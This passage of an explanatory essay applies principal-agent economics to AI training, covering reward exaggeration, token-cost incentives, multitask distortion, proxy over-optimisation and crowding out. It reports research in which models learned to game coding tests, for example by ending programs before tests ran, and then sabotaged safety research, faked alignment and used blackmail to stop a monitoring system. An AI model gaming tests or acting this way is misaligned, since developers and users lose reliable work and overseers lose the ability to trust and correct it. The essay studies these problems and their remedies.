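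In their example, the base model gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader uses these values as rewards, with tau at 1, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the leader sets rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the user gets 1.69. The leader therefore does better by exaggerating the user's preferences than by reporting them accurately. In the basic model, the best beta never exceeded v because the principal had to pay for it. Here the reward gap is three times the true gap in value, and the leader doesn't directly pay for the exaggeration.

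Enormous rewards would make almost every answer neutral, but they would also push the model far from its base, which can make it less coherent and lead it to game the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward and prove that the cap limits how far the model moves. Under the cap, the best reward gives the maximum to every response above a certain threshold of value and zero to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, so it differs from prompt to prompt. In practice, they smooth out the jump at the threshold because a tiny change in a response near it can flip the reward.

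They tested the smoothed version on two models with about eight billion parameters, steering their outputs during generation instead of retraining them. It had the highest average reward in every setting. GPT-4 judged its responses better than or tied with each alternative's in about two thirds of comparisons. The experiments used a learned reward model in place of the user's true values. If that reward model is flawed, exaggerating its preferences may also exaggerate its flaws.

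### What counts as effort

People hold back effort because they get tired and have other things to do. An AI model doesn't have these reasons, so a modeller has to say what its effort cost consists of and who bears it.

Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, are the most natural unit of effort. Sreenivas and Larson measure effort in tokens and also allow for reasoning models that must use a certain number of them before their accuracy rises above zero. This minimum doesn't change how many further tokens are worth using, but it raises the share of the value the agent needs before it will use the model at all.

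A model has no reason to economise on tokens unless using them reduces its reward, and without such a penalty the classic worry about a lazy agent mostly disappears. A developer can add one by subtracting a small amount of reward for each token, so that the model learns to keep its reasoning short. The developer, as principal, then sets c itself. If it sets c too high, it will cause the model to shirk by cutting its reasoning short on hard problems.

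Difficulty can act as an effort cost even when tokens are free. Suppose that on a hard task the base model writes a sound program once in 1,000 attempts and a program that tricks the tests once in 20, or 50 times as often. With tau at 0.5, the model's existing tendencies favour the trick by 0.5 × ln 50, or about 2 units of reward. Both programs pass, so the tests don't offset this advantage. Training strengthens what the model already tends to produce, so it can favour the trick without avoiding work in any ordinary sense.

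### When the agent is a company

The economic model fits most literally when the agent is an AI provider. The provider receives real money, its cost of effort is its computing bill, and it can refuse a bad contract. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give AI agents the same payoff, the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They admit that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it, but argue that a provider may pass on its own priorities to the agent through design or training.

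Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which users complained had become worse at complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the change to two design decisions: the model now decided for itself how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as a sign that AI agents weigh quality against cost. But people at Anthropic chose those settings, so the example is better evidence about how a provider behaves than about what a model prefers.

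The form of payment affects what a provider gains by serving users badly. Under a flat subscription, every token it saves is profit, so it has a reason to settle for lower quality. Payment per token rewards needlessly long answers and creates an opportunity to overcharge. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. The user sees the words but not how the model generated them, and the same words can be split into more tokens, so a dishonest provider could bill for extra ones. The paper proposes a statistical test for a trusted outside auditor who has access to the model's token probabilities.

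A provider can also serve a cheaper model than the customer expects. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such substitutions hard to detect from the responses alone. The customer can instead pay for measured quality, and Sreenivas and Larson's formulas show how much to offer. Suppose a strong model's work is worth at most 100, and the provider needs at least 9% of the value to use any tokens on it. A cheaper model's work is worth at most 60, and the provider needs at least 4% of the value.

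If the customer could be sure of getting the strong model, the best share to offer would be 30%, which would leave the customer with 49. But at 30% the provider earns about 10.8 from the cheap model and 10.2 from the strong one, so it uses the cheap one and the customer keeps only 36.4. At 34% the strong model becomes slightly more profitable for the provider, so it switches, and the customer keeps about 48.5 without having to find out which model did the work.

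This calculation assumes that the customer can measure quality exactly, but in practice evaluation is expensive and noisy. Saig and colleagues point out that a provider might pay for its best model and still get a poor score, so it may invest less than the customer would like. As with a human worker, the noise affects the size of the payment, and the customer has to decide when a closer inspection is worth the cost.

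Some sellers already favour payment by results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon guidance that suggests paying a recruitment agent a fixed sum for each candidate who passes its screening and another for each successful hire. The screening fee is easier to administer because the result arrives sooner, but it gives the provider a reason to pass more candidates, whether or not they suit the job.

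## What goes wrong when the signal captures only part of the value?

In the basic model, the agent has only one kind of effort to make, so the firm can always safely reward a precise signal. This is no longer true when the coding agent must also make its programs secure and the tests don't check security. Extending the model to several tasks shows how much the firm loses and how it should adjust beta.

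### Several tasks and one score

Let a₁ be the agent's effort on the tested behaviour and a₂ its effort on security. Each unit of a₁ adds f₁ to true value and g₁ to the measured signal, and each unit of a₂ adds f₂ and g₂. The list f = (f₁, f₂), with one entry per task, replaces the basic model's v.

True value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short

Measured signal = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, or g·a

Effort cost = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, or |a|²/2

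Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, solves this model for an agent that doesn't mind risk and will accept a negative salary. By the same reasoning as in the basic model, the agent chooses a₁ = βg₁ and a₂ = βg₂, and the principal picks the beta that gives the largest surplus, meaning true value minus effort cost. This surplus is β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2, which is largest at

β = f·g/|g|² = |f| cos θ/|g|

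The lengths of the vectors f and g are |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. Baker used this angle to measure distortion. At the best beta, the surplus is (|f|² cos² θ)/2. In the first best, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2, so the principal obtains a fraction cos² θ of the first-best surplus.

Suppose the firm values tested behaviour and security equally, so f = (1, 1), but the tests measure only the first, so g = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, and the best beta is 1. The agent puts one unit of effort into the tested behaviour and none into security, which produces a value of 1 at an effort cost of 0.5. The surplus is 0.5, compared with 1 in the first best.

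| Signal, g | Angle | Best beta | Effort on each task | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0° | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 18° | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 72° | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Doubling the points for everything changes nothing, because the principal halves beta. A signal that gives security half its proper weight still achieves 90% of the first best, so even a crude measure of a neglected task can add a lot of value. In the last two rows, the score goes up when security goes down. This could happen if the agent removes a password check that gets in the way of a test. The model represents this kind of work as negative effort.

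To model gaming, suppose the second activity is writing code that fools the tests, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is again 45 degrees, and the principal again gets half of the first-best surplus, now 0.25 out of 0.5. But the best beta is only 0.5. At a beta of 1, the agent would produce a value of 1 at an effort cost of 1, leaving no surplus. A weaker reward helps here because the signal rewards a worthless activity, and the agent does more of it as beta rises. In the security example, the signal only omits a task. The agent ignores that task at any beta, so the principal has no reason to weaken the reward on the other one.

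Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add the agent's dislike of risk back to the model. The best beta for a single period becomes f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), so noise and distortion each lower it. In the security example, setting rσ² to 1 lowers beta to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25. A developer training a model can mostly ignore the noise term but not the angle between f and g, because distortion wastes computation that the developer pays for.

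A measure can correlate closely with what people want and still be a poor target for incentives. Gibbons credits Baker with showing why it is a mistake to judge measures by that correlation, as people often do. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager who works only to raise this year's earnings will neglect the long-term investments that also support the share price. Similarly, AI benchmark scores may correlate closely with usefulness across many models because larger models score higher and are more useful, but this doesn't show that training a model to raise its score will make it more useful.

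Removing the explicit reward may not remove the incentive either. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers without a bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and lead to later raises. Similarly, an AI developer might keep a test out of training but use it to decide which version of a model to release. This selects for versions that pass the test, even though none was rewarded for passing.

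The evidence from human workplaces fits the model fairly well. Gibbons describes the car-repair shops of the American retailer Sears, which paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to shut the business down across the state. By contrast, a firm that installs car windscreens raised its output by switching from salaries to payment per windscreen. Installing windscreens is a narrow, easily checked job, so f and g probably point in nearly the same direction.

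### A principal who wants the score

Some principals also value the score itself, such as a developer whose customers choose models from a public ranking. Let m be the value of one point to such a principal.

The principal's benefit from the agent's work is then f·a + m(g·a), and repeating the calculation gives

β = f·g/|g|² + m

Each unit of m raises the best beta by one. In the security example with m = 1, the principal sets beta at 2 instead of 1. The agent puts two units of effort into the tested behaviour, which produce a true value of 2 and cost 2, so the true surplus is zero. The principal is still better off than with a beta of 1, because its own payoff, including the value of the score, rises from 1.5 to 2. For any m, the true surplus in this example is (1 − m²)/2, which is negative when m exceeds 1, meaning that a point of the score is worth more to the principal than the true value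 of the work that earned it.

The damage is greater if the agent can game the signal. With f = (1, 0), g = (1, 1) and m = 1, the principal raises beta from 0.5 to 1.5. The agent then exerts 1.5 units of each type of effort, and the true surplus falls from 0.25 to −0.75. This loss falls on someone other than the principal, most likely the customers who relied on the ranking to judge quality.

In these examples, the principal understands the agent perfectly and chooses the best beta for its own purposes, so advice on designing better rewards won't help. A change in what the principal gains from the score would help. For example, m would shrink if buyers ran their own private tests.

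### When a weaker reward is better

In the model above, effort on one task doesn't make effort on the other harder. This assumption favours strong rewards, and Holmstrom and Milgrom drop it in their argument for weak rewards.

One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. Suppose the contractor is content to work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't care how the hours are divided between care and speed. Let the value of the job be ten times the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. Under a fixed wage, the owner can ask for five hours of each and gets a value of 50. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor earns more by moving every hour to speed, and the value drops to zero. The fixed wage is therefore best even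 though the contractor doesn't mind risk and speed is easy to measure.

This is an extreme case, because the contractor is indifferent between tasks and the job is worthless without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Let k be the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other, so that effort cost is |a|²/2 + ka₁a₂. Each extra unit of effort on the measured task then displaces k units from the unmeasured one. Without noise, the best reward on the measured task is

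β = f₁ − kf₂

This holds as long as the agent still does some of the unmeasured work. With both tasks worth 1, the best beta is 1 if they don't compete, 0.5 if k is 0.5, and close to zero if they compete almost fully. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative beta, so the principal would like to penalise good scores. Since an agent can usually do badly on purpose, the practical minimum is zero. When one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the reward should exceed f₁. For instance, if clearly organised code is easier to get right, rewarding correctness also encourages clarity.

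For an AI, much depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete. A model may have a limited number of tokens to divide between them, as a worker has limited hours, and some choices can't serve both goals. For example, the shortest program that passes the tests may never check its inputs. It also matters whether the model has good behaviour to lose. A weak reward preserves much of the habit in a model that already writes reasonably secure code before training on the tests, but it leaves a model that can't yet write working code incompetent.

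Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that the principal has options besides changing beta. It can make the competing activity harder to pursue, and they argue that such restrictions should be tightest where good work is hardest to measure. They use this to explain why a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during business hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Similarly, instead of weakening the reward for passing tests, a firm could stop its coding agent from editing the test files. The principal can also split the job. In their model, the best division gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A firm might train one model hard on test results and have a second, trained differently, review the code for security. The review would still need its own measure of quality, or a model that reviews well without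 one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry which found that firms tended to use their own employees, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Their theory predicts this if employees have weaker incentives. The finding is only indirect evidence about how workers divide their attention, because it concerns how firms organise work.

### Optimising an incomplete goal without limit

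In economists' models, the agent stops when further reward no longer justifies the extra effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines an agent constrained only by the limits of the world. In its model, a human wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on that goal indefinitely.

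"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. At first, shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises true value, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. By then the proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1, while true value has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 18.

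Their first theorem is that if the robot's progress settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better proxy score, so the state would not have been final. In this extreme case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's competition between tasks, the agent uses up what the signal omits, rather than only neglecting it as in the model without competition.

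The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a property called compactness, which loosely means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. If compactness holds and some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value below any given level.

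One remedy is for the robot to hold every missing attribute constant, if it could, so that each gain in the proxy would be a gain in true value. Another is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right ones to include at the start because they are scarcest. This stops being true when all four attributes reach 5, and the human should then stop the robot. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If the robot might waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

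In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that optimising proxies is dangerous but thinks the second theorem gives the wrong reason. Neth considers a world with two features, happiness and beauty, whose sum is true value. Resources allow both to reach about 3.3, for a total of about 6.6. An agent that maximises happiness alone produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started at 3 and 3, this is a loss. If it started at 2 and 2, it is a small gain, because beauty can't fall below zero. The world satisfies compactness in both cases, so compactness can't distinguish harm from benefit. Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, and proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

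Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that at least one of the missing features is above its minimum in the best achievable world. Given the first theorem, optimising the proxy then never reaches the best world. Actual Balance requires that some missing feature is above its minimum today, and that any world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the world worse than doing nothing would. Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but a developer can use the condition to decide what to investigate, namely whether the things the reward omits are worth more than the most the reward could deliver.

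The two conditions correspond to two losses. In the example, the loss from maximising happiness instead of true value is about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up at most that much to measure and pursue true value directly. Compared with the starting point, there is a loss of 1.75 if the world began at 3 and 3, and a gain of 0.25 if it began at 2 and 2.

Neth also doubts the remedies. People use proxies because some features are hard to measure, but a human who keeps revising the proxy has to know how much every feature matters in every state. A less demanding rule is to stop when things start getting worse, which only requires the human to notice the decline. Even this can fail if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

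These theorems concern the long run and don't give the speed at which true value falls. Optimisation can also go wrong when the proxy omits no attribute. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, considers a proxy that differs from the true goal by an error.

If extreme errors are rare, choosing the highest-scoring candidates still improves the true goal. If they are common enough, *Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that selecting more strictly for high scores first stops helping and then does harm, because the top scores come mostly from errors. Specifying the goal more fully may not be a practical way to avoid this. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under their conditions, making a fixed goal over outcomes safe for a highly capable agent would require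 an impractically large amount of information about human preferences.

### Does every finite evaluation cause reward hacking?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, March 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for the several-task model. It argues that any optimised AI agent, however it is trained, will put too little effort into the aspects of quality its evaluation doesn't cover. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a bug developers can correct.

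The analysis starts from five axioms. The first four are that quality has several dimensions, an evaluation covers only some of them, training makes the agent respond to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are limited. The fifth, that the number of dimensions grows as tools interact, supports a separate argument about agents with many tools.

The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. It cares partly about reward and partly about true value. If γ is the weight on true value and 1 − γ the weight on reward (Wang and Huang write λ for the latter), the agent acts as if each unit of quality in dimension i were worth

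effective weight = (1 − γ)βgᵢ + γfᵢ

If the evaluation misses a dimension, gᵢ is zero and the agent's weight on that dimension is only γfᵢ. The agent divides its budget so that the last unit of effort brings the same return in every dimension. The missed dimension gets too little effort because its weight is a smaller fraction of its first-best value than the weight of any dimension with a positive reward. The proof holds if at least one dimension earns a reward and no reward penalises something valuable. A penalty can reverse the result because the agent must move effort from the penalised dimension to others, and some of it may go to an unmeasured one.

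Wang and Huang then define each dimension's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its true weight fᵢ. A missing dimension has an index of γ. They propose that developers estimate the index before deployment by examining how the reward model's score responds to changes in each dimension. They interpret a high index as a risk of too much effort on that dimension and a low one as a risk of too little.

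The theorem depends on the evaluation giving some dimensions no weight. Wang and Huang often attribute the problem instead to an evaluation that produces fewer numbers than quality has dimensions. They argue that even a reward model that covers every dimension is inadequate if it outputs one score, because the agent can then improve in only one direction. But if that score equals true value (g = f), the effective weights are proportional to the true weights, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the principal would. Conversely, fifty test scores won't protect security if none of them depends on it.

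*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the result as proof that an agent optimising a "finite-dimensional evaluation signal" must under-invest in what the signal omits. The claim about omission is correct, but it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the signal. The theorem therefore gives developers no reason to spend money on many scores rather than on one score with better weights. Under-investment is still a practical concern, because nobody has a score that equals true value for a complex task. Its severity depends on how wrong the weights are, which can be measured by Baker's angle but not by counting scores.

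When the agent has a fixed budget of effort, an index above 1 does not necessarily mean over-investment. It does in Baker's model, where effort on each task depends only on that task's weight. Suppose the budget is fixed, quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the three true weights are all 1, and γ is 0.5. The rewards are 10 for correctness, 1.2 for speed and nothing for security. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

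| Dimension | Reward | Distortion index | Share of effort | First-best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10 | 5.5 | 95% | 33% |
| Speed | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4% | 33% |
| Security | None | 0.5 | 1% | 33% |

Speed has an index above 1 but gets about 4% of the effort instead of a third, because correctness takes nearly all of it. In this example, a dimension gets too much effort only if its index exceeds about 3.25. If the reward is instead 10 for all three dimensions, every index is 5.5, yet the agent divides its effort ideally. It can't over-invest in every dimension, because its budget is fixed.

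A developer can still use the index to decide which dimension to look at first. The one with the lowest index falls proportionally furthest short of its first-best share, and the one with the highest exceeds its share by the largest proportion. But the developer should compare the indices with each other, not with 1. The index is undefined for pure gaming because the formula divides by fᵢ, which is zero.

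A distortion that developers can't eliminate can still be small. With the rewards in the table, the agent delivers about 73% of the true value it could produce with the same budget. If the developer cuts the reward for correctness from 10 to 1.2 and changes nothing else, security remains unmeasured and still gets too little effort (about 9%), but the agent delivers 95% of the achievable value. Wang and Huang prove that some loss remains under their assumptions, and leave measuring its size in real systems to future experiments.

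## How does the agent's own motivation change the best incentive?

In the basic model's examples, gamma was zero and the agent worked only for its reward. If the agent also has intrinsic motivation, so that gamma is above zero, each unit of effort brings it γv in satisfaction as well as β in reward. Its effort then rises from β/c to

a = (β + γv)/c

With v = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.4, the agent puts in four units of effort without any reward. For an AI, "satisfaction" only means that the system's choices consistently favour true value.

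### Paying an agent that cares

Whether the principal should now weaken the incentive depends on the salary. If the salary can fall as far as necessary, the principal cuts it until the agent's payoff, including its satisfaction, is zero. The principal's payoff is then

(1 + γ)va − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2

The best beta is still v/(1 + rcσ²), the same as without motivation. Another unit of effort is worth γv more, since the principal captures the agent's satisfaction through the lower salary. But the agent is already working harder, so another unit also costs it γv more, and the two effects cancel. In the earlier example with r = 2 and noise of 0.5, beta stays at 5, effort rises from 5 to 9, and the principal's payoff rises from 25 to 73. The agent is paid 17 for work that costs it 53 in effort and risk, and its satisfaction of 36 makes up the difference. A charity whose staff could earn more elsewhere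 also relies on their satisfaction to make up for lower pay.

An agent can like its job without caring about the result. In Su's model of AI agents, the agent gets a payoff from tasks framed as part of its continuing role. This payoff doesn't depend on effort, so within a single task it works like a salary. It can make the agent more willing to accept the task, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do the task well.

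If the salary is fixed at zero and the agent doesn't mind risk, motivation does lower the best beta. The principal keeps (v − β)(β + γv)/c, which is largest at

β = v(1 − γ)/2

| γ | Best beta | Effort | Total reward | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 49 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

A higher beta raises the reward for every unit of effort, including units the agent would have supplied without a reward. The more such units there are, the more of the reward is wasted. A fully motivated agent makes the first-best effort with no reward at all.

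These savings depend on knowing gamma. A principal that mistakes an unmotivated agent for a fully motivated one will offer no reward and get no work. The opposite mistake, offering a beta of 5 to a fully motivated agent, still leaves the principal with 75.

### A motivated agent and a flawed score

A developer doesn't pay for the rewards it gives in training, so it saves nothing by lowering beta. It may still have reason to do so if the score is flawed. Take the earlier security example, in which the firm values tested behaviour and security equally, f = (1, 1), and the tests measure only the first, g = (1, 0). Let the agent have a fixed budget for its total effort cost. It then spends the whole budget, and its effort points in the direction βg + γf. Reward and motivation pull on it like two ropes. With γ = 0.5, the results are:

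| Beta | Direction of effort | Share of achievable true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 95% |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 89% |
| 5 | (5.5, 0.5) | 77% |

Any reward makes this motivated agent's work less valuable, because it shifts effort away from the balance the firm wants. This happens whenever the score weights the two activities differently from the firm. An agent without its own motivation has no reason to do anything at a beta of zero, and would deliver 71% at any positive beta.

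This conclusion is too strong if the agent can decide how much computation to use, because a reward then also increases total effort. If the developer pays for that computation, the β that maximises true value minus effort cost is 1 − γ times the best β for an unmotivated agent. In the example, γ is 0.5, so the best β falls from 1 to 0.5. The agent then puts one unit of effort into tested behaviour and half a unit into security. The surplus is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an unmotivated agent and 1 in the first best. In general, motivation multiplies the loss from distortion by (1 − γ)², so a γ of 0.5 removes three quarters of it.

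Neither calculation applies to a model that still has to learn the task from the reward.

### When rewards weaken motivation

So far gamma has been constant. Psychologists and some economists believe that rewards can reduce it, an effect they call crowding out. Suppose gamma starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.2 for each unit of beta until it reaches zero, with v = 10, c = 1 and no salary.

| Beta | γ | Effort | Principal's payoff |
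|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

At first, each unit of beta adds one unit of effort but removes two by lowering γv by 2. Once the agent has no motivation of its own left, raising beta increases effort as in the basic model, but effort exceeds its unpaid level only when beta is above 4. Even then the principal is worse off, since the best paid contract leaves it with 25, compared with 40 if it pays nothing. If gamma had started at 0.2, the principal would have got only 20 without paying, so it should have set beta to 5.

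If crowding out is mild, with gamma falling by 0.05 per unit of beta instead of 0.2, effort never drops. The best beta is then 1, compared with 3 when gamma is constant. A principal therefore needs to know how fast motivation falls.

### The evidence from people

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found a pattern much like the one in the table. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a kind of IQ test. Every student received 60 shekels for attending, and three of the four groups of 40 also received money for each correct answer. The average score was 28.4 in the group with no extra pay, 23.1 in the group paid 0.1 shekels (about three US cents) per correct answer, 34.7 in the group paid 1 shekel and 34.1 in the group paid 3 shekels.

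In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected donations for charity from door to door, with 30 pairs in each group. Pairs that worked without commission collected 239 shekels on average. Those promised 1% of what they collected averaged 154, and those promised 10% averaged 219.

The statistical evidence for the drop is weaker than the result's fame suggests. *Pay Enough*, the working-paper version (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), reports p-values of about 0.09 and 0.10 for the gaps between no payment and the smallest payment. In the quiz, much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group scored below 16, compared with six in the unpaid group. Without these students, the 0.1-shekel group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, and the difference was no longer significant. But in the donation experiment, the drop was clear even among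 the ten most successful pairs in each group, who collected 439 shekels unpaid and 316 for a 1% commission.

Paying enough restored performance, but it might not have been profitable for a principal. A principal who gains one shekel per correct answer nets 28.4 shekels from the average unpaid student, about 20.8 from one paid 0.1 shekels per correct answer, and nothing from one paid 1 shekel. Likewise, if the commission had come out of the donations, the charity would have kept the most money by offering no commission. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as principals in the quiz on these terms and choose between paying 0.1 shekels per correct answer and paying nothing. 46 of them chose to pay.

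Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money changes how people see the arrangement, so effort drops abruptly as soon as payment is above zero and then rises with the amount. In the table, by contrast, motivation declines gradually. If they are right, a principal can't avoid the drop by keeping the reward small.

A principal can also discourage people by controlling them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment in which the principal could impose a minimum level of performance before the agent chose how much to do. In the basic model this can only help, because it forces the laziest agents to do more and doesn't affect the others. But most agents responded by doing less, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner later repeated parts of the experiment four times, with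 476 people in all. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. Control therefore seems to crowd out people's own motivation, but a principal shouldn't assume that this outweighs the ordinary effect of incentives.

In 2003, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered an explanation that doesn't require rewards to change what people like. The principal often knows more than the agent about how unpleasant the task is or how good the agent is at it. The agent can then take a generous bonus as a sign that the task is unattractive, since a principal has more need to offer one when it is. Suppose our agent believed c was 1 but concludes from a bonus of 5 that c is 2. With gamma still at 0.4, the agent makes 4.5 units of effort while the bonus lasts, slightly more than its original four, but only two after the bonus ends.

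A principal who understood this would never offer a bonus that reduced effort immediately, because offering nothing would be cheaper and work better. The theory therefore explains delayed damage more easily than the quiz results, unless principals misjudge the effect, as most of Gneezy and Rustichini's did. The theory fits a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe. Deci let students play with a puzzle over three sessions and paid one group for solutions in the second session only. In the third, that group spent less time on the puzzle than the students who were never paid. Behaviourist critics replied that one round of payment is weak evidence of how repeated rewards affect people.

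### Does training have a similar effect on AI?

Deci's question is the more relevant one for AI, since a deployed model no longer receives the rewards that shaped it. If training on a score reduced gamma, the model would behave worse in situations that don't affect the score. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported something of this kind in 2025, after training models on coding tasks with tests the models could cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

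MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that if the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. This remedy is called inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed, and told the model about tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model used blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and whether it framed a colleague for breaking the rules. Misbehaviour rose as cheating spread during training. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

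The spread varies in strength. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs, one model framed the colleague in 27% of trials and misbehaved in about 6% of cases overall. The largest model, with about 120 billion parameters, hardly changed.

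Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompts on one small model, with a single run per prompt, and found no clear benefit. On two of the measures, the highest rates of misbehaviour occurred with such prompts. In the discussion under their post, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Jose and Stastny had five runs per condition, so their positive result deserves more weight, though it also comes from a single model.

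In people, rewards for good work appear to weaken motivation, an effect called crowding out. These models were rewarded for cheating, so a closer comparison is a model that earns its reward honestly. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way with the tricks disabled. Most of the models that cheated misbehaved more than the comparison models on the blackmail and framing tests, although one comparison model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. On this evidence, rewarding cheating is the main cause of the misbehaviour, and rewarding honest work has little effect.

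A better model for AI would therefore have gamma fall as training rewards gaming more, with that reward equal to beta times the weight the score gives to gaming. If the weight is zero, the developer can raise beta as much as it likes without lowering gamma. If the weight is positive, raising beta both encourages gaming and lowers gamma in other tasks. The developer should therefore start by changing the tests so that they give gaming less weight, rather than by reconsidering the size of the reward, as an employer worried about crowding out would.

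Blackmail and sabotage suggest that the agent either has a negative gamma or benefits privately from the harm. An agent that only lacked motivation, with a gamma of zero, would be indifferent to the firm's interests and have no reason to blackmail anyone.

Inoculation prompts change what cheating implies about the agent that does it. This effect is hard to express in terms of beta and gamma alone, since the reward and the cheating are the same with or without the prompt. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss a broadly similar psychological theory by Daryl Bem, in which people infer their own motives from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. Breaking a rule suggests bad character in a way that doing the same thing with permission does not. Jose and Stastny offer an explanation that doesn't require a model to reflect on itself. The text a model learns from presumably links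 cheating with other misconduct, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

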